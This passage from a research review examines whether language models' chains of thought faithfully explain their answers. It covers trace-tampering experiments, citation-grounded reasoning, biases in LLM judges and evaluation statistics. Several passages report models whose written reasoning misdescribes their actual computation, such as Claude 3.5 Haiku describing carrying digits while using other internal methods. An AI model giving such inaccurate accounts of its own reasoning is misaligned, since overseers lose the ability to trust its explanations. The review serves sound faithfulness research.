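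The low rates for the DeepSeek model don't necessarily mean that it ignored its trace. It learned from the outputs of a reasoning model, and it may have noticed the false step and corrected it. A correct final answer looks the same whether the model ignored the error or fixed it. Jia and Mu used an LLM judge to distinguish the two, but the share of non-wrong cases that it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

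### When the trace contains the decision

The largest effect of changing a trace was in a model that steers a car, reported in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The model receives camera images and an instruction, such as to leave an underground car park. It writes a description of the scene and an analysis, then outputs a decision such as "turn right". With its own traces, its decisions had an F1 score of 72.14%. The score fell to 11.84% when the team replaced every trace with the same text about a different situation, and to 16.80% when they kept the model's own traces but randomly inverted the words for directions.

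The trace clearly affected the decision, but the model may have copied the decision stated in the trace without following the argument for it. The paper's sample trace ends by stating that "the navigation decision is to turn right", and inverting the directions changes that sentence too. This is another case of leakage. A better test would delete the stated decision and change only the evidence, for instance by having the trace describe the exit sign as pointing left. Lin and colleagues also created a more concise kind of trace, and their example of it omits the decision, but the two replacement tests used the original kind.

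The same replacements had little effect on a second task, in which the model plots a path towards a target such as a parked car. The average distance between its path and the correct one rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the unrelated trace and 1.88 with the inverted directions. In the sample trace for this task, the model writes only that it will slow down and steer to the right. It then has to give five pairs of coordinates, which the trace doesn't contain.

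To measure the effect in another way, the team replaced the trace with meaningless padding and calculated

*c* = log p(correct decision | image, prompt, trace) − log p(correct decision | image, prompt, padding).

The average was 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the trace typically made the correct output about six times as likely for navigation and 1.1 times as likely for paths.

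A trace can have a large effect on decisions without improving them. A version of the model trained to navigate without writing a trace scored 73.49%, slightly better than the version that reasoned first. Another version, which scored 74.50%, was trained to give its decision before its explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the decision.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They base part of this argument on hint tests and on traces where the model corrects an error without saying so. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct value, 13, so following the written steps would give a different answer.

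They also argue that such mismatches are to be expected, because a transformer does many computations in parallel while a trace describes one step after another. The trace can therefore cover at most part of what happens. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

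"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret a model. The paper recommends that researchers keep using reasoning traces to communicate but verify them before treating them as explanations.

Barez and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine that a doctor can check. They accept that this can help but worry that doctors will trust the model too much and miss systematic errors. They also consider the reply that better models will produce more faithful traces. They answer that larger models' traces may only become more plausible, and they cite Lanham and colleagues' finding that faithfulness fell as models grew.

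Cox and colleagues argue that if a model knows the right answer and an evaluator gives it a trace with a mistake, people would usually want it to ignore the mistake, but tests that insert errors count this as a failure of faithfulness. The models that depend most on their traces are also the easiest to mislead by tampering with those traces, as the car's navigation scores illustrate.

A more limited defence of chain of thought is that a trace is informative when the model can't do the task without it. If the model has to write down partial results to solve a problem, a reader can examine them. The experiments fit this view fairly well. Cox and colleagues had the most trouble predicting answers in advance on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and Jia and Mu found that errors carried through more often on harder questions.

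Even then, the model may not be using the words as a reader would understand them. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to solve harder problems using meaningless filler tokens. In other experiments they cite, models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Wei and colleagues tried dots as filler in 2022 and found that they did not help, but their models had not been trained to use them. To show that the meaning of a step matters, an evaluator has to change that step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

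### Judging from a single trace

Most users have one trace and one answer and can't run such experiments. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether any method can identify individual unfaithful traces. Two experts read more than 1,000 traces from four models and labelled about a third unfaithful. In some of these, the model seemed to have built its reasoning around an answer it had already chosen. The others had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

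The team then compared eleven detection methods with the experts' labels. LLM judges generally agreed most with the experts, with F1 scores as high as 79. The method that inserts mistakes into the trace scored 66.7 on algebra problems answered by a Llama model, but only 15.4 on biology questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. Shen and colleagues explain that changing a step is informative only if the answer depends on that step, and that reasoning about facts often contains steps that don't matter much.

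But the experts had only the text to judge from, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this kind of judgment. The most common sign of unfaithfulness they recorded was a skipped step, and a model can leave a step out of the written trace whether or not the rest of the trace led to its answer. An LLM judge's labels may match the experts' because both are based on the same flaws in the text. When an intervention test contradicts a label, the label may be wrong. The benchmark measures how well a method reproduces expert opinion about a trace, not whether the trace caused the answer.

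### Two links in a grounded trace

The 2026 experiments used traces without citations, so they don't show whether anchors make a trace more likely to produce the answer. But anchors make this easier to test, because they identify the passages that the answer supposedly depends on. The evaluator has to check two links, from the source to the trace and from the trace to the answer.

For the first link, she deletes the passage that the model cited and reruns the model from the start. Then she restores the passage, deletes an uncited one of similar length, and reruns the model again. Suppose the model refuses the refund with a probability of 0.95 when it has the whole policy, 0.40 without rule 2, and 0.94 without a rule about opening hours. Deleting rule 2 lowers the probability by 0.55, and deleting the other rule lowers it by 0.01. The difference of 0.54 suggests that the model used rule 2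 and wasn't just reacting to a shorter document. If deleting an uncited passage, such as the supervisor's note, had a large effect, the trace would have left out something that affected the answer.

If deleting rule 2 has no effect, the policy may say the same thing elsewhere, or the model may have learned in training that shops usually refuse opened software. Reversing the rule tests the second explanation. If the policy now says "Refunds allowed for opened software", a model that follows the policy should approve the refund, while one that relies on what it learned in training will still refuse.

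Neither test establishes the second link, because the model can take rule 2 directly from the policy when it writes its answer, whatever its trace contains. The evaluator can separate the policy's effect from the trace's by changing the rule in the policy and the quotation in the trace independently, then having the model generate only the final answer.

| Rule 2 in the policy | Rule 2 as quoted in the trace | Answer if the model follows the trace | Answer if it follows the policy |
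|---|---|---|---|
| Bars the refund | Bars the refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Allows the refund | Bars the refund | Refuse | Approve |
| Bars the refund | Allows the refund | Approve | Refuse |
| Allows the refund | Allows the refund | Approve | Approve |

Only the second and third rows can distinguish the routes. In both, the trace contains a misquotation, and the model may notice this and go back to the policy. That would be good behaviour in a shop, but the test would count it as ignoring the trace. The evaluator should therefore let the model write a little more before it answers and check for an explicit correction. She should also change or delete the conclusion that follows the quotation, since the model might otherwise copy it.

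Another test is possible when software uses a model's bounding boxes to fetch parts of an image, as it does for VGR. The evaluator can leave the box in the trace but have the software return a different region. If the answer never changes, the model probably isn't relying on the image regions it gets back.

### Citations added afterwards

A model may settle on an answer first and then find a passage that supports it, and checking the citations won't reveal this. The shop's model, for example, refuses every software refund and cites rule 2 each time.

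To look for this, the evaluator can copy "No refunds for opened software" into an unrelated document, such as a notice about staff parking, and add it to the file. If the model now cites the parking notice, it may be matching its answer to any text that contains the right words, or it may have read the rule there and used it. To find out, the evaluator can delete the rule from both places. If the model is just as likely to refuse the refund as before, its answer didn't depend on either passage.

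If a model writes its answer before its citations, the citations can't have caused the answer, although they can still help someone verify it. Requiring quotations first allows them to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that they will, because the answer may already be available to the model before it writes anything.

A different design has the model produce the answer and the explanation separately from one reasoning sequence. Call the sequence *r* and the explanation *e*. The model first writes *r*, then draws the answer from p(*a* | *q*, *R*, *r*) and the explanation from p(*e* | *q*, *R*, *r*). It doesn't see the answer when it writes the explanation, or the explanation when it writes the answer, so it can't fit one to the other. In the refund case, *r* might be a list of partial decisions:

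> Item is software: yes. Seal broken: yes. Rule 2 applies: yes.

If the model copies these decisions into both outputs, the explanation will match the answer because both come from the same decisions. But *r* might also include the verdict, and the model could then write an explanation to fit it. Or the model might refuse whatever *r* contains and use the list only for the explanation. The evaluator can check by changing "Seal broken: yes" to "no", correcting the line about rule 2 to match, and having the model produce both outputs again. If the explanation now says that the seal was intact but the answer is still "refuse", the explanation came from *r* and the answer did not.

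## How can evaluators compare the two kinds of reasoning fairly?

A fair comparison has to remove or measure anything that could sway evaluators other than how well each trace supports its decision. Suppose the manager is deciding whether the shop's model should write free prose or cite the file. She shows her staff one trace of each kind and asks which better supports its decision. They might prefer the grounded trace because it is longer, because they read it second, because its decision happened to be right, or because the citations make it look careful.

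### Producing the pairs

Both traces in a pair should come from the same model, answering the same question with the same source in its input. If only the grounded version gets the shop's file, the comparison measures the value of having the file rather than the value of citing it. The two prompts should also be the same, except that the grounded one asks for an anchor on each claim taken from the source.

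The two traces should also end in the same final output. If one ends in "refuse" and the other in "approve", an evaluator who knows the policy will tend to favour the trace with the correct decision, regardless of its reasoning. Researchers can have the model write several traces of each kind for every question, then pair a free-prose trace with a grounded one that reached the same answer.

Asking the model to justify a given answer in both formats would be easier, but neither trace could then have caused the answer, and a model may argue differently when it is defending a fixed conclusion. Changing the answer after the model has written the trace is worse, because the reasoning will usually lead to a different answer. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) did this on purpose in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* to create examples of bad reasoning. They replaced wrong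 answers in solutions with the right ones, which left almost no valid reasoning.

Matching the answers excludes some questions from the comparison. Suppose the researchers start with 260 refund cases, and in 60 of them the model never reaches the same decision in both formats. The comparison then covers only the other 200. If the 60 are hard cases where having to cite the policy changed the model's decision, the comparison misses what may be the largest effect of grounding. The researchers should therefore report how many cases they dropped and how often the model was right in each format across all 260.

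A model may also settle on its answer in hidden thinking before either visible trace begins. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model or one that lets them turn hidden thinking off.

Researchers can also create a third version of each trace by removing only the anchors from the grounded trace, so that "Rule 2 of the policy is 'No refunds for opened software'" becomes "The shop does not refund opened software". This helps separate two effects of citing a source, which can change what the model writes and also gives the reader somewhere to look. If evaluators rate this version as highly as the grounded trace, the anchors themselves added little, and any advantage over the free-prose trace comes from the claims the model chose to make.

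### Asking one question at a time

Each kind of support needs its own question, and evaluators should see only what they need to answer it.

| Question | What the evaluator sees | What stays hidden | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer follow from the trace? | The question, the possible answers, and the trace without its stated answer. Cited passages replace bare citations. | The model's answer and the rest of the source | One of the answers, or "inconclusive" |
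| Does the source back the trace? | The question, the trace without its stated answer, and the whole source | The model's answer and whether it was right | "Backed" or "not backed" for each step, plus any omission that would change the answer |
| Which trace supports the answer better overall? | The question, the answer, the source and both traces | Which prompt produced which trace, and whether the answer was right | First, second or tie |

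The first row is the answer-hidden test. The second is step-by-step checking plus a search for omissions, which is meant to catch traces like the one that leaves out the rule on faulty goods.

Different people should answer the first two questions, so that nobody judges the argument with the whole file in mind. Before the final comparison, each evaluator should also rate only one version of a given case, because someone who has just seen rule 2 quoted in the grounded trace will remember it when reading the free-prose one.

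Different people rate the two traces in a pair, and some are stricter than others. To balance this out, one group rates the grounded traces for odd-numbered cases and the free-prose traces for even-numbered ones, while a second group does the reverse. Each format then gets half its ratings from each group, so a strict group lowers both formats' scores by about the same amount.

Causal support is missing from the table because testing it means rerunning the model. Researchers need to make comparable edits to the two traces. If they change a quoted rule in the grounded trace, the model can detect the change by checking the policy, but the policy contains nothing that contradicts a changed claim about what shops usually do in the chain-of-thought trace. The model may then keep its answer more often with the grounded trace simply because the edit was easier to detect. A fairer test edits a fact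 that appears in both traces and in the source, such as the broken seal.

### How reasoning sways a judge

It is also risky for evaluators to ask whether the answer is correct and treat the reply as a measure of support, as Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) show in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The researchers had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then asked ten LLM judges whether each answer was correct. The judges saw the answer either alone or with the reasoning behind it. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, which counted as a pass, and "uncertain" otherwise.

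Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, correctly answered only 23.2% of 500 factual questions from Natural Questions. When the same model judged its answers, it marked 57.8% as correct without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 43.0% as correct without the reasoning and 18.8% with it, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

The paper also reports "overconfidence", which it defines as the proportion of wrong answers that a judge accepts. But the figures in its tables are percentages of all answers, not just the wrong ones. For the Qwen judge, the figure without the reasoning is 38.2%. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, the judge accepted 38.2/76.8, or about 50%, of the wrong ones. With the reasoning, it accepted 65.8/76.8, or about 86%. The table below gives the recalculated rates, first without the reasoning and then with it. It also includes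 answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model that got 46.4% of the questions right.

| Model that answered | Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 75.8% → 50.6% | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
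| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% → 55.8% | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

Claude's improvement on the Qwen answers is less impressive than it looks, because the reasoning made Claude much stricter, and a stricter judge scores better when most answers are wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.8% of the time. Claude did better than that, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers.

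Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% when the reasoning was included. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning was plausible and well organized even when it led to a wrong answer. Stronger judges have appeared since, but these results are a reason to test a judge on the traces it will rate, because the same judge can be too strict with one model's reasoning and too lenient with another's.

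The mathematical results show why researchers should analyse right and wrong answers separately. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 84.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. When the Qwen judge was given the reasoning, its agreement with the truth rose slightly on these answers, from 85.0% to 86.6%, but fell from 67.9% to 57.9% on a balanced sample of 70 right and 70 wrong answers. Both times, the reasoning made the judge accept more answers, both right and wrong, which raises agreement only when most of the answers are right.

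These judges rated the answers rather than the support for them, and they had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so the study doesn't measure how well a judge would answer the questions in the earlier table. But a judge that accepts an answer because the reasoning sounds good may also accept a claim or an inference for the same reason, which would favour whichever format sounds better to that judge.

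### Labels, order and length

Evaluators should not know which trace the researchers call "grounded". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested how labels affect LLM judges. The judges compared two summaries of the same document. In the main tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Without labels, a judge based on Mistral-7B chose the first summary 550 times out of 1,000. When the first was labeled as the work of a language model and the second as the work of an older kind of software, it chose the first every time.

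The result is hard to interpret, however. When the team swapped the labels, the Mistral judge still chose the first summary 1,000 times out of 1,000, so it can't have been just following the label. The presence of any labels may have biased it towards the first summary. Either way, leaving them out is easy and has no downside.

Removing the label doesn't hide the format, because evaluators can still see which trace has citations. *HoT*, a study of highlighted facts, suggested that visible evidence may make readers less careful. To measure this effect, researchers can add decoys, which are grounded traces whose anchors point to real but irrelevant passages. If the refund trace cites the rule on opening hours instead of rule 2, a careful evaluator will mark the step as not backed. The share of decoys that pass shows how much credit evaluators give a trace just for having citations.

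The order of the traces matters only for the final question, where evaluators see both. A randomly chosen half of the evaluators should read the grounded trace first. An LLM judge can compare each pair in both orders, and if it picks whichever trace comes first, the researchers should record a tie. Kawabata and Sugawara used a design close to the one needed here, in which a model chose between two explanations of the same answer to the same question. The model compared each pair five times in alternating order, and they took the majority choice.

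Their experiment also shows how a preference for length can build up. The team compared explanations in pairs, then compared the winners with each other until one remained. As the team added explanations and comparisons, the final winners got longer, and verification models trained on them got worse at identifying valid reasoning. More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove a bias that affects every vote, such as a preference for length.

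Grounded traces are often longer because they include quotations. Researchers can set the same word limit in both prompts, then pair traces whose lengths differ by no more than, say, 10%. If quotations count toward length, the grounded trace has less room for its argument. If they don't, the grounded trace is longer on the page, and evaluators may reward that. Neither choice is neutral, so it is sensible to run the analysis both ways and see whether the result changes.

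Padding the shorter trace is not a good solution, because irrelevant text can make judges pass fewer answers. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into the reasoning behind a new set of answers. When the sentences came at the start, the share of answers passed fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for the Qwen3-8B judge, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, DeepSeek-V3.1 was then rejecting nearly every right answer.

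The effect was usually smaller when the sentences came at the end. With GPT-4o, for example, the pass rate fell only to 39.2%. This could matter for grounded reasoning, because quotations, page numbers and box coordinates also interrupt the prose, often near the beginning. They are relevant, unlike the sentences in the experiment, so the penalty may be much smaller or absent. If a judge that can't see the source finds that the answer follows from the version of the grounded trace without anchors but not from the original, the interruptions probably caused the difference.

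### Evidence before scores, and scores before a preference

An evaluator who states a preference first may look for reasons to justify it. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalization bias when LLM judges do it, and they tested a remedy that divides the evaluation into three stages.

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under four headings (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) and quotes the text that supports each note. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
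2. The software locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 under each heading, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to decide which summary wins, and the judge justifies the result from the notes.

In one test, the judges first saw the wrong labels and then learned the right ones. The texts hadn't changed, so the verdicts shouldn't have either. Judges who gave only a verdict and a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Judges who used the three stages changed theirs in 5% to 22%.

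Telling the judges which qualities to consider was not enough. When they had the four headings but no locked notes, they changed their verdicts about as often as before, and some biases became worse. Padding one summary with repetition shifted 9% to 14% of their verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% for the plain judges and at most 2% with the three stages. Headings such as "completeness" may make it easier for judges to justify rewarding length.

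But the three-stage method returned a tie for 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. That was appropriate for summaries of nearly equal quality, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also have done well, so these tests don't establish that the method can detect a real difference. The five judges were also small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Anyone using the method to compare traces should first try it on pairs where one trace has a known fault, such as the invented 14-day limit.

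In the refund case, an evaluator using this method would copy out the policy line that supports or contradicts each step, then mark the step, and only then judge the whole trace. If she can't find a line to copy, she has to mark the step as unsupported, however reasonable it sounds.

Separate ratings are also more informative than a preference. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) looked for the qualities that lead people to prefer one model's reasoning to another's. They took reasoning questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, from two collections of human preferences. LLM judges rated the responses on 12 qualities, and the three lead authors rated a sample. The team then trained a statistical model to predict the human preferences from these ratings and measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

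Correctness, plausibility and completeness contributed most to preference. Plausibility is not a form of support, so preference combines at least one quality that matters for support with one that doesn't. In the smaller collection of 80 questions, consistency with the source was associated with a lower chance of being preferred in some of the ratings. That may be due to chance in such a small sample, but it is a reason not to use preference as a substitute for evidential support.

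Li and colleagues also ranked the models separately on each quality. GPT-4 was among the best overall, but on the smaller collection the older GPT-3.5-turbo beat it on arithmetic accuracy and avoiding self-contradiction. A single ranking would have hidden this, and it could also hide a difference between the two kinds of reasoning if one gave better evidential support and the other better inferential support.

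Splitting a judgment into separate qualities helps only if each quality measures one thing. The paper's "faithfulness" criterion covers whether the model's actual computation or the evidence provided supports the reasoning. This merges causal and evidential support, so a well-cited trace that had no effect on the answer could score either high or low. The question given to evaluators should specify which kind of support to rate.

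Broad numerical scores can also be high when most of a model's answers are wrong. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used visual puzzles from China's civil-service exams, for which people had written out the correct reasoning. OpenAI's o1 solved only 6 of a sample of 40, yet three LLM judges gave its reasoning average scores of 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10 for how well it matched the human reasoning.

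Bi and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overrate reasoning. But the two results measure different things, since a model can follow the right reasoning most of the way and then pick the wrong option. Comparing scores from the same judge is more revealing. Llama 3.3 gave o1's reasoning 8.20, and it gave 9.40 and 9.85 when comparing the human reasoning with expanded versions of it. Its scores for mostly unsuccessful reasoning and for correct reasoning were less than two points apart, which leaves little room to distinguish two decent traces.

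The two DeepSeek-R1 judges also raised their scores for o1 when shown its final choice, although most of its choices were wrong. One average rose from 6.35 to 7.80. Llama 3.3 lowered its scores slightly. These changes are another reason to hide the answer until evaluators have finished rating the steps, and to ask them whether a particular line supports a particular step instead of asking for a score out of 10.

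### Counting the pairs

In an invented example, researchers rate 200 pairs of traces and count a trace as supportive only if it passes both the inferential and the evidential question. Both traces are supportive in 110 pairs, only the grounded one in 40, only the free-prose one in 22, and neither in 28.

The grounded traces are supportive in 110 + 40 = 150 cases, or 75%. The free-prose traces are supportive in 110 + 22 = 132, or 66%. The difference is 9 percentage points.

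To judge whether chance could explain this, the researchers can use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. The 138 pairs in which both traces got the same result don't favour either format, so the test uses only the other 62. If the formats were equally good, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the split should be close to 31 and 31. With *b* for the pairs that favour the grounded trace and *c* for those that favour free prose, the test statistic is

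χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324/62 ≈ 5.23.

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. For 5.23, the probability is about 2%, so the result is fairly good evidence of a difference. It says much less about how large the difference is. With *n* pairs, the standard error is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(62 − 1.62) / 200 ≈ 0.039.

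A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 1.4 to 16.6 points. The advantage could be too small to matter to the shop, or large enough to justify changing how the model writes. A study half the size with the same proportions would have split 20 to 11 (χ² = 2.6). Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the smaller study couldn't have ruled it out.

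The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 cases come from only ten shops, one badly worded policy could produce the same error in 20 cases. The researchers should then treat each shop as a unit, for example by recalculating the difference many times, each time with a new random selection of shops. The same problem arises if they count several pairs from one question as separate cases.

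The combined figure can also hide a trade-off. Suppose the source backs every step in 176 of the grounded traces and 148 of the free-prose ones, while the answer follows from 160 of the grounded traces and 170 of the free-prose ones. These numbers are consistent with the totals of 150 and 132. Grounding would then improve evidential support by 14 points but reduce inferential support by 5, perhaps because the model quoted rules without explaining how they applied. The manager might fix that by asking the model to state the missing step, but she wouldn't know to do this from the 9-point difference alone.

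### What wrong answers reveal about the evaluators

Everything so far depends on accurate ratings, but researchers usually have no independent record of which traces support their answers. Wrong answers provide a partial check on them. If the source is consistent and settles the question, no trace can give a wrong answer both full inferential and full evidential support.

The argument is short. Let *a* be the model's wrong answer and *a*\* the right one. If the source *R* establishes every step of the trace *S*, and the question and the steps establish *a*, then the question and the source together establish *a*:

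*R* ⇒ *s*ᵢ for every *i*, and *q*, *S* ⇒ *a*, so *q*, *R* ⇒ *a*.

But the source settles the question, so *q*, *R* ⇒ *a*\* as well. The two answers can't both be right, so the source would have to contradict itself. It doesn't, so either at least one step lacks backing or the answer doesn't follow from the steps. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with the trace has made a mistake, and the researchers can know this without reading the trace.

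Evaluators must count an output as wrong only if it is wrong according to the source, because a trace can fully support, for example, the made-up forecast from the stand-in weather tool. If the shop's policy contains two conflicting rules, good traces could support both decisions. If the file doesn't settle the case, there is no right answer to compare with.

Support also has to be complete. If steps only need to be likely, a trace can reach a false conclusion even when the evaluator makes no mistake. The same can happen when rules have exceptions, so the evidential evaluator has another reason to look for omissions. If she fails every trace that overlooks an exception, a wrong answer can pass both questions only through an evaluator's mistake.

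Suppose the model's decision was wrong in 30 of the 200 pairs. The invented results then divide as follows.

| Model's answer | Both supportive | Only grounded | Only free prose | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 108 | 32 | 20 | 10 | 170 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| All | 110 | 40 | 22 | 28 | 200 |

Every "supportive" rating in the second row is a mistake. For wrong answers, evaluators gave that rating to 10 of the 30 grounded traces (33%) and 4 of the 30 free-prose traces (13%). The difference accounts for 6 of the 18 cases by which grounded reasoning was ahead.

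When only right answers are counted, the grounded traces are supportive in 140 of 170 cases and the free-prose traces in 128, so the difference falls to 7.1 points. McNemar's test gives (32 − 20)²/52 ≈ 2.8. A difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the result, which had seemed fairly secure, no longer reaches the usual 5% threshold.

The evaluators may also have been too generous to grounded traces when the answer was right, which this check can't detect. Subtracting 33% and 13% from the other results would be wrong, however, because evaluators may make different mistakes with right answers, and 30 cases are too few to measure the difference in leniency precisely. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time even if evaluators were equally lenient to both formats.

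When the model rarely makes mistakes, researchers can add wrong answers deliberately. They tell the model to argue for a wrong decision, once in free prose and once with citations, and mix these traces with the ordinary ones. Having the model justify a given answer is a bad way to produce the main pairs, but it is acceptable here because these traces only test the evaluators. A hundred such traces of each kind would show fairly well whether citations make evaluators less careful.

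Sometimes the answer key will be wrong. If several careful evaluators find nothing wrong with a trace for a "wrong" answer, someone should check whether the answer is right or the source is less clear than the researchers thought.

To measure whether evaluators are too strict, researchers need traces in both formats that they have already verified line by line, so they can count how many of these the evaluators reject. Traces with wrong answers can't be used for this, because failing them is always the correct overall verdict. Traces with right answers still need to be verified, since the reasoning behind them is often bad. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-4 check the explanations that Llama-2 7B, a small 2023 model, wrote for yes-or-no questions, and only 19% of the explanations for right answers were valid.

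## What have direct comparisons found?

Most head-to-head studies since 2025 compare two styles of chain of thought or two different models. Some don't measure support at all, and instead test whether a trace helps a reader predict the model, which trace people like better, or how closely a trace matches an image. These studies answer narrower questions than the one the shop's manager would ideally have, in which one model defends the same decisions both in free prose and with citations, and evaluators judge each kind of support separately.

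### Predicting the model's next answer

If the manager understands why the model refused one refund, she should be better at predicting its decision on the next one. Simulatability measures this improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) follows Hase and Bansal (2020) in distinguishing two versions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer to the same question that the explanation is about, so an explanation that reveals the answer scores well. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the model's answer and explanation for one question, then predicts its answer to a different question.

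Hong and Roth ran the counterfactual version of the test in two phases, with a language model as the reader. Let *q* be the first question, *a* the model's answer and *e* the explanation. Let *q*′ be a second question about the same passage, and *a*′ the model's actual answer to it.

1. The predictor sees *q*, *a* and *q*′, and guesses *a*′.
2. The predictor sees the same things plus *e*, and guesses again.

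The score is the improvement between the phases:

Δ = accuracy with *e* − accuracy without *e*

Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test based on Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should reply "NA" to those. Hong and Roth gave the questions to three small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and used GPT-5-mini as the predictor.

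The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either as reasoning before the answer or as a short justification after it. The rest came from MExGen, a program that alters parts of the passage, records how the model's answer changes, and ranks sentences and words by their influence. Hong and Roth put the top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed template. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the top-ranked evidence more fluently.

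The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The same sentence plus its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
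| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, the chain of thought corrected 332 predictions, made 43 correct ones wrong and made no difference to the other 829. Length doesn't explain its lead over the quoted-sentence explanations, since Llama's chains of thought averaged 31 words and those explanations averaged 36.

The chains of thought in this comparison were themselves loosely grounded, however. Hong and Roth instructed the models to cite evidence from the passage at each step, and one of the printed traces begins "The context states that Arthur Woolf patented". The quoted sentence gives a reader the evidence with no argument. The result therefore favours reasoning that draws on the passage over a bare quotation, but it does not show how reasoning that ignores the passage would have done.

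The gains may also have arisen simply because the predictor didn't see the passage. The paper's formula includes the passage in the predictor's input, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions, the model's answer and, in the second phase, the explanation. Without the passage, the predictor would benefit from any explanation that repeated useful facts from it, even one that revealed nothing about the model. One of the paper's examples suggests that this happened. The second question asks for the founding date of the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor first guessed 1890. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which dates from 1263. After seeing this, the predictor correctly switched to NA. A predictor that could read the passage would have had little reason to guess 1890.

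Similarly, a trace that quotes rule 2 would help someone who has never seen the shop's policy predict the model's decision on a sealed box. But it would help her just as much to predict the decision of any other model that follows the policy.

### Borrowing another model's reasoning

Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the model by giving the predictor one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answer.

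| Chain of thought written by | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Llama's reasoning raised Llama's own score by 24.0 points and the other two models' scores by an average of 18.2. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

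The Llama figures probably exaggerate how much of the gain is specific to a model's own reasoning, because they compare predictions of different models, and explanations of any kind may help more with some models than with others. Mistral's reasoning, for instance, improved predictions of Llama and Qwen more than predictions of Mistral. Comparing figures within a column is fairer because the predicted model stays the same. In each column, the model's own reasoning helps most, but only slightly. The average gain is 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 points, about nine-tenths as much, with another model's.

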